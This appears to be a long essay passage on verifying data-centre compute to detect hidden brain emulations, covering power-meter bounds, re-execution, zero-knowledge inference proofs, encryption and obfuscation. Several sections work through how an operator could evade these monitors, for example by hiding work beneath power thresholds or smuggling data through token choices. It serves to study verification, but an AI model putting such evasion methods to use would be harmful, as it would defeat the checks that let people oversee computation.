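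A spiking simulation would probably cause an alarm. Kimpson's non-AI jobs included some that spend most of their time waiting for memory, as a spiking simulation does, and the check flagged these. An emulation built from trained networks is a harder case, since decode is also limited by the speed of memory. There is some evidence that the check is strict enough. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, the check flagged all of it, although the same model on the same chip was doing both prefill and decode. But the scores for declared work, which went up to 0.68, overlapped slightly with the scores of everything else.

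Event-based emulations might also be awkward to declare, because a reference recorded while an emulated lawyer was working might set off the monitor when she slept. The verifier would have to record a reference for her in every state the licence allowed.

The check would be much less useful at a site licensed to run emulations. The same program running a different mind file would probably produce a very similar power draw, since the calculations are the same and only the connections and their strengths differ. The monitor could detect emulation work on chips that were supposed to be idle, but it probably could not detect that the operator had replaced the licensed lawyer's emulation with somebody else's, or that two copies were taking turns on the same chips at half speed.

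All of this extrapolates from one small language model on one chip. The disguises did not adapt to the detector, and they did not include LoRA training diluted with inference, which was the hardest to detect in the classifier studies. Operators who serve many models would need far larger references, and Kimpson did not test that case. No one has tried the check with a meter on a whole building. In their simulations of such a meter, Kimpson and colleagues expected it to take about ten readings a second, compared with about 200,000 for Kimpson's probe, and to sit behind power equipment that smooths and dilutes the signal.

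### Why a power reading fits many workloads

A verifier might instead ask how much work a chip did, and compare the total with the operator's declaration. Every operation uses energy, so hidden work should show up as extra power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden work a perfect power meter would still fail to exclude. They start from

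P = r · F + P₀,

where P is the power, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is the overhead, meaning the power the chip draws for everything else, such as cooling and leakage. The meter gives only P. A chip that does few expensive operations can draw exactly as much power as one that does many cheap ones, and the verifier cannot tell which happened.

The operator has a lot of control over r. Kimpson and colleagues multiplied matrices on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU, in five number formats with six patterns of numbers. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers chosen to flip as many bits as possible. The format alone changed the energy about 13-fold, because wider numbers need more circuitry. The values of the numbers changed it nearly 2-fold, because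 a transistor uses most of its energy when it switches, and multiplying zeros switches very few transistors.

### The energy bound and the capacity limit

Suppose the operator declares C_d operations over some period and secretly does C_h more. The total energy is

E = r_d · C_d + r_h · C_h + E₀,

where r_d and r_h are the average energy costs of a declared and a hidden operation, and E₀ is the energy that goes into overhead. The verifier knows C_d, and knows from laboratory measurements the range within which r_d and E₀ must lie. An honest operator could use as much as

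r_max · C_d + E₀,max,

so the verifier can raise an alarm only if the meter shows more than this.

A cheating operator does the declared work as cheaply as possible, at r_min, and keeps the overhead at its minimum. The difference between this and the honest maximum is energy it can spend on hidden work without causing an alarm. If hidden operations cost at least r_h,min each, the number of them is at most

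C_h = [(r_max − r_min) · C_d + (E₀,max − E₀,min)] / r_h,min.

It is easier to express this as a share of the chip's capacity. Let K be the number of operations that the chip could do in the same period at full speed, in the declared number format, and let h = C_d / K be the share of that capacity taken up by declared work. Dividing by K gives the energy bound:

C_h / K = h · (r_max − r_min) / r_h,min + (E₀,max − E₀,min) / (r_h,min · K).

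The first term is the uncertainty about how much energy the declared work used. It grows with h, because more declared work gives the operator more room to misstate that energy. The second term is the uncertainty about overhead, which remains even if the operator declares no work. Both terms are larger when hidden operations use less energy.

Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, which is at most a share 1 − h of the total. If the chip does hidden operations γ times as fast as declared ones, the capacity limit is

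C_h / K ≤ (1 − h) · γ.

Hidden work must fit within both the chip's spare time and the uncertainty in its energy use. As declared work increases, the energy uncertainty grows and the spare time shrinks, so the operator can hide the most work when the chip is partly loaded.

### What the A100 measurements gave

Kimpson and colleagues considered a case in which the operator declares 16-bit work and the verifier can confirm the format. The declared work then costs 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. The overhead varied by 41.2 watts between a cold chip and one that had just finished a heavy job, including an allowance for errors in the meter. Hidden 8-bit work cost at least 0.51 picojoules per operation, and the A100's published peak speed for 8-bit work is twice that for 16-bit, so γ is 2. With a capacity of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the two limits are

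energy: 2.14h + 0.26

capacity: 2(1 − h).

They meet at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16. The operator could therefore declare 42% of the chip's capacity and hide another 116%. The total exceeds 100% because capacity is measured in 16-bit operations, while the hidden operations are 8-bit, which the chip does twice as fast. If the hidden work also had to be 16-bit, the worst case would fall to 66%.

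The 1.16 figure is pessimistic in that no single program may be able to reach every extreme at once. But it may be too optimistic because Kimpson and colleagues could not control the chip's clock speed, which stayed within about 3% while they measured the energy used by declared work. An operator who could vary the clock would also vary the voltage, and they estimate that this could change the energy per operation by a further factor of 1.5.

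They also demonstrated part of this gap in an experiment. In an honest ten-second run, the chip multiplied matrices filled with numbers that take a lot of energy to multiply, then idled. In a cheating run, it did the same number of multiplications with numbers that take less energy, and used the energy saved to do hidden 8-bit work. The cheating run's energy stayed below the alarm threshold. The declared work took up 22% of the chip's capacity, and the hidden work was equivalent to 41%.

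### What would narrow the bound

The verifier can reduce the bound by learning more about the work. The table gives the worst case after each addition.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden work, as a share of declared-format capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also what the declared work costs in energy, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Also that the hidden work costs as much as the 8-bit language-model work they measured | 0.071 |
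| Also that the chip was never cold during the period | 0.059 |

Running the declared work again lowers the bound most, because it shows which numbers the chip multiplied. The operator then can't claim that low-energy work used a lot of energy. But the bound of 0.34 assumes that the verifier's measurement agrees with the operator's chip to within 0.05 picojoules per operation, a figure Kimpson and colleagues based on tests of several A100s. With chips from another manufacturer, they expect a bound of about 0.54. The verifier must also know the clock speed at which the operator ran the work, or the bound stays close to 1. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of determining the clock speed is ready for use. An antenna beside the rack might eventually measure it, because circuits radiate at the frequency at which they switch.

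The next step excludes hidden work that uses little energy because it multiplies zeros. Kimpson and colleagues converted most of a layer from a trained language model to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text. The layer used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. That minimum is a reasonable assumption for a hidden AI model, but Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that it applies to all useful work.

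Most of the remaining 0.059 comes from uncertainty about overhead. If a trusted instrument measured the overhead directly, the bound would fall to 0.030.

### One emulation among 100,000 chips

At a site with 100,000 A100s, a bound of 0.059 corresponds to 5,900 chips' worth of operations. This is only a rough guide, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and give no bound for a whole site. A site-wide bound would have to account for cooling, power conversion, and the operator's freedom to divide the work unevenly.

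Those 5,900 chips could do about 1.8 × 10^18 operations a second. How many emulations they could run depends on the estimate of the computing power each one needs. The more detailed designs that Zanichelli and colleagues considered need about 10^19 operations a second, so the hidden chips would run one emulation at less than a fifth of normal speed. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses 10^15, Joe Carlsmith's preferred estimate in a 2020 survey of the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities in a brain-like way. At that rate, the hidden chips could run about 1,800 emulations.

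Memory limits also make an emulation harder to hide. Its synapses would fill an estimated 7,000 to 21,000 H200s, and Feng and colleagues cite an earlier simulation with 86 billion neurons that occupied 14,012 GPUs. The 5,900 chips represent spare time across 100,000 chips, each of which also has to hold its declared work in memory. Spread evenly, 1 to 3 petabytes of synapses would take 10 to 30 gigabytes of each chip's 80. An inference server that kept its memory full would have no room for that, even if it was doing little arithmetic. The bound does not count this restriction, which helps the verifier.

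The number format also matters because an emulation would probably use 32-bit arithmetic, which the A100's general-purpose cores do at one-sixteenth of its top 16-bit speed. By the measure Kimpson and colleagues use, a site of 100,000 chips running only 32-bit code would do at most 6,250 chips' worth of operations. The verifier can therefore learn very little about how much of the site an emulation could occupy from a bound of 5,900 that assumes 8-bit work.

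Energy is probably a better measure for a program that spends most of its time moving data. Under the strictest conditions, the operator can hide about 46 watts per chip, or 4.6 megawatts at a site with 100,000 chips. By the earlier estimate, a human brain emulation at normal speed would draw 7 to 17 megawatts, so the operator could hide one running at between a quarter and two-thirds of normal speed, if the chips had enough memory and could exchange spikes fast enough. If the verifier knew only the number format, the operator could hide about 18 megawatts, enough for one emulation at full speed. These figures combine measurements from very different hardware, and a more efficient emulation would be easier to hide.

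An operator can hide more power at a larger site. At a site of 10,000 chips, an operator could hide less than half a megawatt under the strictest conditions, so one emulation would run at 3–6% of normal speed. Power metering might therefore be more useful for ruling out a working emulation at small sites than at the largest ones, where one emulation is a small part of the load.

All of these bounds assume that the declared work ran, which a power meter cannot confirm. An operator could skip that work and use its entire energy allowance on an emulation, and the total energy use would look normal.

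## Proofs and re-execution of declared computations

A verifier can check that the declared work ran by repeating some of it, whereas a power meter cannot confirm this. An operator that will not reveal its data may be able to supply a cryptographic proof instead. Researchers have developed both methods mainly for AI models.

### Committing first and sampling later

The operator divides its declared work into small pieces, such as one group of requests to a language model, and keeps a record of each piece's program, input and output. It sends the verifier a hash of every record. The hashes commit the operator to its records, because changing a record would change its hash. The verifier then picks some pieces at random, asks for their records, reruns those pieces on its own computers and compares the outputs.

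If a share f of the pieces is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f = 1% and k = 300, this is about 95%. The total number of pieces hardly matters, so 300 checks work as well for a month of computing as for a day. If only one piece in 10,000 is false, 300 checks will find one 3% of the time, and the verifier would need about 30,000 checks to reach 95%. Even without fraud, if one piece in 1,000 gave a different result on the verifier's computers, a sample of 300 would contain a mismatch about 26% of the time.

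The operator chooses what to commit, so it could leave some work out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose removing that choice by having network taps hash everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash. The data would go to a facility that checks compliance without revealing the contents. The taps use passive optical splitters, and the two sides generate random numbers jointly, so neither has to trust the other's processors. The proposal is a design, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

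### When the same calculation gives different answers

Comparing outputs is easy only if re-running an honestly declared computation gives exactly the same result, and on AI chips it often doesn't. The chips round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the chip rounds away the 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that a language model's results change with the low-level code, the number of requests the chip handles together and the order in which it adds numbers. If one token changes, all the later text may change too.

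A verifier can stop such differences from building up by feeding the model the text that the operator served and checking one token at a time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to catch an attacker who hides a stolen model's parameters in its ordinary replies. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a random number then selects one. If the operator has committed to the seed that generates the random numbers, the verifier can replay the prompt on a trusted server and see which token the seed selects. If the operator served a different token, that is suspicious unless rounding could have caused the difference, as when the random number falls close to the boundary between two tokens. The paper presents two ways to estimate how much variation to expect without an attack, and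 tests the method on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters.

Long streams of text make this harder. If the check wrongly flagged one honest token in 10,000, a stream of 50,000 honest tokens would trigger at least one false alarm more than 99% of the time. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) finds that repeating a fixed per-token alarm flags nearly every honest stream but misses an attacker who ignores the seed. A patient attacker leaves little evidence in any one token, so the verifier has to combine evidence across the stream, as the test for a building's power meter did over a day.

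### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

Re-running part of a declared computation requires the operator to hand over the model and the data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The operator commits to the model's parameters once, then attaches to each reply a proof that the committed model produced it. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the parameters.

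The prover first writes the computation as equations between whole numbers, using remainders after division by a fixed prime. It must also show that the numbers never grow large enough to wrap around, or a false equation could pass. Much of a language model's work consists of long sums of products, and a method called sumcheck verifies these without redoing them. Suppose the prover claims that 2^n terms add up to v. It labels each term with n binary digits and finds a polynomial g(x₁, …, xₙ) that gives the right term whenever every x is 0 or 1. It then sends the verifier a polynomial g₁(x₁), which is g summed over all the other digits. The verifier checks that

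g₁(0) + g₁(1) = v,

picks a random number r, and asks the prover to show that the terms of g with x₁ = r add up to g₁(r). Each round halves the number of terms, and after n rounds the verifier has to check only one value of g against the commitments.

A prover who starts from a false total has to send a wrong polynomial at some point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a check at a random r misses the error with a probability of at most d/q, where q is the number of values r can take. In Solberg's system, q is about 2^124. For functions that are not sums, such as rounding, the prover puts the permitted pairs of inputs and outputs in a table and proves that every pair it used is there.

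### How much slower proving is

Proofs for large models were impractical until recently, and some of the fastest systems date from autumn 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which Anthropic built with academic and industry partners. It can prove the replies of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) compares FlashProve with an earlier system, VerInf, and with one from the company Attestable. The table also includes Solberg's Sable and the older zkLLM. The systems run on different chips and prove somewhat different statements, so their times are only roughly comparable.

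| System | Model parameters | Proving time per 1,000 tokens | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | About 390 seconds | Approximates some functions |
| VerInf | 400 billion | 14.3 hours | Speed |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 13–19 seconds | No published code |
| Sable | 32 billion | About 23 seconds | Does not keep the parameters secret |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds | At most 1,024 tokens at a time |

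FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable, measured against his own inference software. Against a faster standard package, the figure is about 90. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6 cents at public GPU prices. Checking a proof takes much less computation, at 17 seconds on an ordinary processor for FlashProve and 19 for Sable.

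The proofs vary in what they hide. FlashProve conceals the parameters but not the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the parameters. Each Sable proof reveals a little of the model, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would expose all the parameters. Sable therefore suits open models, or auditors who are allowed to see the parameters.

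Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, and its answers differ from the usual version's. According to Solberg, Sable's most likely next token differs from the original model's at 13.7% of positions, and FlashProve's differs at 6.8% or 9.4%, depending on the text. Even at 6.8%, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in 1,000 times if the differences were independent. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched FlashProve's version at every position. An honest operator would therefore have to serve customers the whole-number model for its replies to pass the check.

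In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to prove replies from unmodified commercial inference software, with no false rejections in tests on 1.85 million blocks of calculation. The clearest result, which took 450 seconds of GPU time, is for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so the claim needs independent testing on large models.

A verifier can accept weaker evidence to save time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to every intermediate value and then reveals the values along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The method is less secure than a mathematical proof because it assumes that different models produce distinguishable internal values. Alternatively, an operator could fully prove a sample of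 its replies. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, treats this as a backup to re-execution. If a proof takes 50 times as much computation as inference, proving a random 1% of replies would increase an operator's total computation by about half.

### Logged training runs

Training is harder to check than inference because each step depends on the one before. In proof-of-learning, the developer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used between saves. The verifier picks an interval, loads the parameters saved at its start, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next save. Because rounding makes exact agreement unlikely, the verifier has to accept some difference between the two.

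A dishonest developer could try to invent a training history that passes the comparison. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) make this harder by having the developer commit in advance to the random seed used in training. Their general approach, proof-of-training-data, should show which data produced a model and how much computation the training took. According to Baker and colleagues, testing for data and code designed to fool such checks is still an open problem.

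Zero-knowledge proofs of training exist but are slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of LoRA training on a model of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A faster method, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), examines only the finished model. It proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The proof took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters, regardless of how long they were trained, but it does not show how the developer trained them.

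### Work the operator did not declare

Re-execution, zero-knowledge proofs and training logs can show that the declared work ran, but not that nothing else did. An operator could serve a chatbot, prove every reply, and run an emulation on the same chips whenever they were idle. Kimpson's co-located training worked this way, and every reply from the declared model would have passed a re-run. A proof also does not show which chips did the work, so an operator could generate the proof in one building and run the emulation in another.

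An operator can also hide undeclared work inside declared work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of extra computation introduced through data that the operator says is for training. A verifier who repeated the job would get the same result and might not notice the extra computation.

Another approach is to stop undeclared results from leaving. Cankaya and colleagues describe a gateway that removes signals hidden in the timing or headers of network messages, aiming to make it infeasible to send such results out through the tapped wires. This could work against a hidden emulated lawyer, because she earns nothing if nobody receives her advice.

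But advice takes far less data than the model parameters that most such defences protect. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, in *Defending against model weight exfiltration*, put the output of inference servers at about a terabyte a day, or roughly 250 billion tokens. Suppose rounding left the operator a free choice between two tokens at one position in 1,000. The operator could then hide about 2,900 bits a second. Stealing a terabyte of parameters at this rate would take nearly 90 years, but the same rate could carry the words of more than 100 lawyers dictating at once, if each spoke 150 words a minute and a word took around ten bits after compression.

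### Filling a chip's memory and spare time

Some researchers would instead leave the chip no spare capacity for undeclared work. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* considers a treaty between states under which an operator may run only an agreed computation. The operator mixes that computation with random numbers from the verifier, so that the verifier can check the result. Some versions add a time limit, which would prevent the operator from running anything else if the chip had to work at full capacity to meet it. If the agreed computation does not fill the chip, the verifier could add useless but checkable work.

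In the earlier calculation of how much work an operator can hide from a power meter, this filler would raise h, the declared share of the chip's capacity, towards 1, so the spare capacity, 1 − h, would fall towards zero. The main drawback is the extra electricity. At a site with 100,000 H200s, each drawing up to 700 watts, filling the 40% of capacity that the agreed work left idle could increase power use by up to 28 megawatts.

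The verifier also has to know how fast the agreed work can run, and Baker and colleagues list this as another open problem. If an operator secretly had a program 10% more efficient than the verifier thought possible, a site of 100,000 chips would have about 10,000 chips' worth of computing time left over, which is within the estimated range for one emulation.

An alternative is to fill the memory with the verifier's data, to show that this data has overwritten whatever was there before. Monfared and colleagues' memory puzzle filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory, and Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* extends the idea to all the available memory in a machine. The verifier can send the data over the network, which is slow, or have the machine calculate it from a short random key. With a key, the operator might store none of the data and recalculate each answer on demand, so the calculation has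 to take long enough for the verifier to notice the delay.

Some memory can't be wiped because it holds drivers and keys. A first test on one rack reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. An emulation's mind file, at 1 to 3 petabytes, would fit in the leftover space of 10 to 30 such racks. A wipe would therefore interrupt a hidden emulation but might not destroy it, and the operator could resume it from the last save. Barring storage drives from the racks should help, but a copy elsewhere on the site would still survive. Neither kind of memory filling seems to have a published test at a whole site with an operator trying to cheat.

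### Repeating part of an emulation

No verification study seems to have re-run a spiking simulation, so we can only reason about how these methods would apply to emulations. An emulation resembles training more than inference in that each state depends on the last. A verifier would need a saved mind file, a record of everything the emulated person saw and heard after that save, and a later save to compare with the result of the re-run.

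Rounding could make the comparison useless. Spikes from other chips may arrive in a different order in each run, and because rounding depends on the order of addition, the sum of a neuron's inputs may differ in its last digit. Eventually a neuron close to its threshold would fire one step earlier in one run than in the other, and its targets would pass the difference on. If the gap between the runs doubled every 10 milliseconds of brain time, it would grow from one part in ten million to full size in 23 doublings, or less than a quarter of a second. After that, the two runs would be different trains of thought in the same person, and the verifier could not tell whether a mismatch came from rounding or fraud.

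Whole-number arithmetic would solve this, since whole numbers give the same sum in any order. The emulation would also have to take its random numbers from a recorded seed. Solberg's whole-number language model is somewhat worse than the original at predicting text, and nobody knows what the equivalent loss would be for a person. The verifier could instead compare very short stretches, before the differences grew, but that would require many more saves. Even one save an hour would produce 24–72 petabytes a day.

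To re-run a whole brain emulation, the verifier would need to control as many chips as the emulation itself uses, an estimated 7,000 to 21,000 H200s. Re-running a sample of single chips' shares would take far fewer. The operator would record the spikes that reached each chip, and the verifier would check that they produced the recorded outgoing spikes and the next state. An operator who had run a different mind would have no genuine records of the licensed one, so most of the sampled shares would fail the check.

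A zero-knowledge proof could keep the person's memories secret, but it would take far more computing than the emulation itself. Sable's prover commits to about 1.3 billion numbers a second on one GPU. An emulation at normal speed would produce at least one number per neuron per step and one per delivered spike, or about 1.7 × 10^15 a second. At Sable's rate, proving all of this would take about 1.3 million GPUs, 60 to 190 times as many as the emulation would need. Proving one random second in every thousand would take about 1,300 GPUs. The true figures would probably be higher, because proof systems save work by reusing one commitment to fixed parameters, which they can't do for synapses that keep changing as the emulation learns.

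### Does a re-run count as a copy?

A verifier who re-runs an hour of an emulated lawyer's day repeats every calculation from that hour. If emulations are conscious, the lawyer presumably lives through the hour again. Any limit on the number of running copies would need to specify whether the re-run counts.

If the cap counted re-runs, an operator already running the maximum number of emulations could be audited only if one of them stopped or the regulator kept a place free. Re-running three hundred one-minute samples would add five hours of someone's life per audit. Exempting re-runs seems reasonable if the cap is meant to protect wages, because the same inputs produce the same answers, so a re-run does no new work. But the verifier's computers would then hold a working mind file, and anybody who changed the inputs would have an extra emulated lawyer outside the cap. An exemption also wouldn't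 spare an emulated lawyer from having to repeat a terrible hour.

Re-running one chip's share at a time would largely avoid the problem, since each re-run would involve less than one seven-thousandth of a brain. A zero-knowledge proof might not avoid it. Sable's prover goes through the language model twice, recalculating intermediate values that it lacks the memory to store. The prover for an emulation would also need every intermediate value, and the operator would probably have to run the lawyer again to get them. This re-run would happen on the operator's own chips, where the verifier has the least control over what else the lawyer is asked to do.

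## What encryption and obfuscation hide, and what they cannot

Most ways of checking a computation require the verifier to see some of it, but an operator or tenant can hide much of it. Confidential computing keeps a job's program and data secret from the company that hosts it. Homomorphic encryption keeps data secret even from the chip that does the calculations. Program obfuscation lets someone run a program without learning how it works. Only confidential computing currently has low enough overhead to hide a job as large as a brain emulation.

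### What the host can no longer see

A regulator could ask cloud companies to look for emulations among their tenants' jobs, since the companies can normally read their tenants' memory. Confidential computing encrypts that memory so that they can't. The company can still see the virtual machine's initial contents, because it loads them, but these may be little more than a loader that later fetches the emulation program and the mind file over an encrypted connection.

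A cloud company could refuse to start any machine whose measurement it does not recognise, but many customers choose confidential computing so that they don't have to tell the company what they run. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) lists Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil as companies with AI products of this kind. As these products spread, regulators will learn less from cloud companies.

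A dishonest operator could also use confidential computing as an excuse by renting its own chips to a shell company, running an emulation on them, and truthfully telling inspectors that it cannot read its customer's memory. But the host can still see how many chips the job uses, how long it runs, how much power it draws and how much data it sends. Gloria Z notes that memory access patterns also remain visible.

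### Calculating without decrypting

In homomorphic encryption, a client encrypts some numbers, a server calculates with them in encrypted form, and only the client can decrypt the answer. In a simplified version, the client has a secret key s and encrypts a number m as a pair (a, b), where a is random and

b = m + e − a · s.

The small random error e makes the scheme secure. Anyone with the key can compute b + a · s = m + e, which is close enough to m. If the server adds two such pairs, the result decrypts to m₁ + m₂ + e₁ + e₂, so the server has added two numbers without seeing either. The server can also multiply, but only a limited number of times in a row before it must refresh the encrypted numbers, a slow step called bootstrapping. It has to approximate other functions with additions and multiplications.

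Researchers have run Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on encrypted text. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) report how long the model takes to process a prompt, and *Cachemir* (2026) reports how long it takes to generate each new token.

| Work | Hardware | Time |
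|---|---|---|
| Reading 128 tokens (Fan and colleagues) | One H100 | 366 seconds |
| Reading 128 tokens (You and colleagues) | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| Reading 128 tokens (You and colleagues) | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| Writing one token (*Cachemir*) | GPU | 97 seconds |

Reading 128 tokens without encryption takes about two trillion operations, or roughly 10 milliseconds at a fifth of an H100's peak speed. The faster encrypted run on one H100 therefore takes about 9,000 times as long. An article that Slashdot reposted in March 2026 gives a similar slowdown of thousands or even tens of thousands of times. It also describes Intel's Heracles chip, which speeds up homomorphic encryption as much as 5,000-fold compared with an Intel server processor. But *Cachemir* found that GPUs already do most of the basic operations 100 to 1,000 times faster than ordinary processors.

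The slowdown would probably be much worse for a biophysical emulation. Encryption hides which neurons have fired, so the server can't skip the silent ones. It would have to update every synapse at every step, which by the earlier estimate is 1,250 times as many updates as an event-based simulation makes. If encryption slowed each update only 1,000-fold, one second of thought would take about two weeks on chips that could otherwise run the emulation at normal speed. An emulation built from trained networks would avoid the 1,250-fold increase in updates, because such networks use all their numbers anyway. At the language model's 9,000-fold slowdown, one second of thought would take two and a half hours.

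These systems also hide less than the operator of an emulation would want. Fan and colleagues encrypt the user's text but leave the model's parameters readable on the server, and they treat the architecture and running time as public, so an inspector at the server could copy the whole model. To protect a mind file, the operator would have to encrypt the synapses too, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one.

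### Programs that run but cannot be read

An obfuscator rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. Commercial obfuscators rename variables and add useless code, which slows an analyst down but offers no guarantee. Cryptographers wanted a much stronger kind, called a virtual black box, where anyone holding the obfuscated code should learn only what they could have learned by giving the program inputs and looking at its outputs.

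Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Their argument uses two long random strings, a and b, and two programs. Program C outputs b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on a for a limited time, and outputs 1 if the result is b.

Someone who can only try inputs has almost no chance of guessing a, so C looks to them like a program that always outputs 0. But someone who holds an obfuscated copy of C can run D on it. The copy still does what C does, so D outputs 1, which shows that C does not always output 0. Barak and colleagues then combine C and D into a single program that no obfuscator can protect.

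The proof does not help a verifier much, because it relies on a program designed to defeat obfuscation and does not show that an emulation would be hard to obfuscate. It also does not rule out a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, iO makes their obfuscated versions impossible to tell apart in any practical amount of time.

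That guarantee sounds modest, but in theory it could hide an emulation completely. Suppose an operator writes a weather model that turns into an emulated lawyer when somebody types a secret password. The program does not store the password. It applies a scrambling function f to whatever the user types and compares the result with a stored string y. An inspector without the password sees only weather forecasts, and reading the code should not help, for the following reasons:

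1. The function f turns short strings into much longer ones, so nearly all long strings are not outputs of f. If f is a good scrambler, nobody can tell y from a random long string.
2. If y were a random string, almost certainly no password would work, and the program would only ever forecast the weather.
3. It would then always give the same outputs as an ordinary weather model padded to the same size, so iO would make the two indistinguishable.

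The inspector therefore cannot distinguish the program containing the lawyer from the padded weather model. But iO doesn't hide a program's size, so the padded model would have to be as large as the emulation. That would be petabytes of data, which an inspector might reasonably find suspicious for a weather model.

No operator could do this today. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed that iO for all programs is possible if some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, but the result does not address speed. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reviews the efficiency of several constructions, including one whose output grows as the fifth power of a formula's size. Ignoring constant factors, a formula with 1,000 gates would become an object of size 10^15. The output of newer methods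 grows almost in proportion to the program's size, but these methods require a short proof that the two programs being compared are equivalent.

In the best-known early test, Apon, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*, obfuscated a program that checks whether a 16-bit input matches one secret value. The obfuscation took about seven hours on a 32-core machine and produced 31 gigabytes of code, which needed about three hours to check a single input. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, proposed a more efficient construction but still described indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as "far from practical". PSE's project roadmap, *Machina iO*, lists obfuscating programs with at least 64 bits of input as a goal for 2026.

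### Rice's theorem

Even with readable code, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves as a particular emulated person. Rice's theorem rules out such a procedure for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

To see why, suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program emulates the lawyer. Take a program M that emulates her and any other program Q. Write a program R that runs Q, discards the result, and then runs M. If Q eventually stops, R behaves as the lawyer. If Q runs forever, R never reaches M and never answers. The checker's verdict on R would therefore reveal whether Q stops.

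Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every Q. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. So the perfect emulation checker cannot exist either. (If the checker counted a program that never answers as an emulation, the same argument would work with an ordinary program in place of M.)

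The theorem is a weak obstacle for a regulator, because it rules out only a checker that is always right about every program, including programs with no limit on running time. A regulator can accept a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" and refuse to license any program that gets this answer. It can keep a list of known programs and permit nothing else. It can also test a program on sample inputs and accept some errors.

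Real computers also have limited time and memory. The verifier can find out whether a program given a certain input will simulate a neuron within its next billion steps by running it for a billion steps. Checking every possible input is also possible in principle, but a program that takes only 300 bits of input has more possible inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. In practice, a cheat is protected because checking them all would take too much computation.

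In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) say it is unclear how much Rice's theorem matters for work on accelerators. They point out that a verifier can avoid the issue by logging the operations a chip performs instead of predicting them from the code. They also suggest giving developers access to chips only through a restricted programming framework. For example, a framework could forbid data-dependent loops, which would rule out an event-based emulation but not a time-based one.

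### An emulation stored as a neural network

Rice's theorem does not apply to a finished neural network that does a fixed number of multiplications for each input, because it always stops. An emulation in this form would still be harder to identify than a biophysical one, which solves equations for neurons and has code that refers to neurons, synapses and spikes. An inspector who reads the trained network's code will find a standard inference program, which may well be on the approved list. The network's parameters make it behave as the lawyer, and nobody knows how to tell from billions of numbers whose mind they reproduce, if anyone's.

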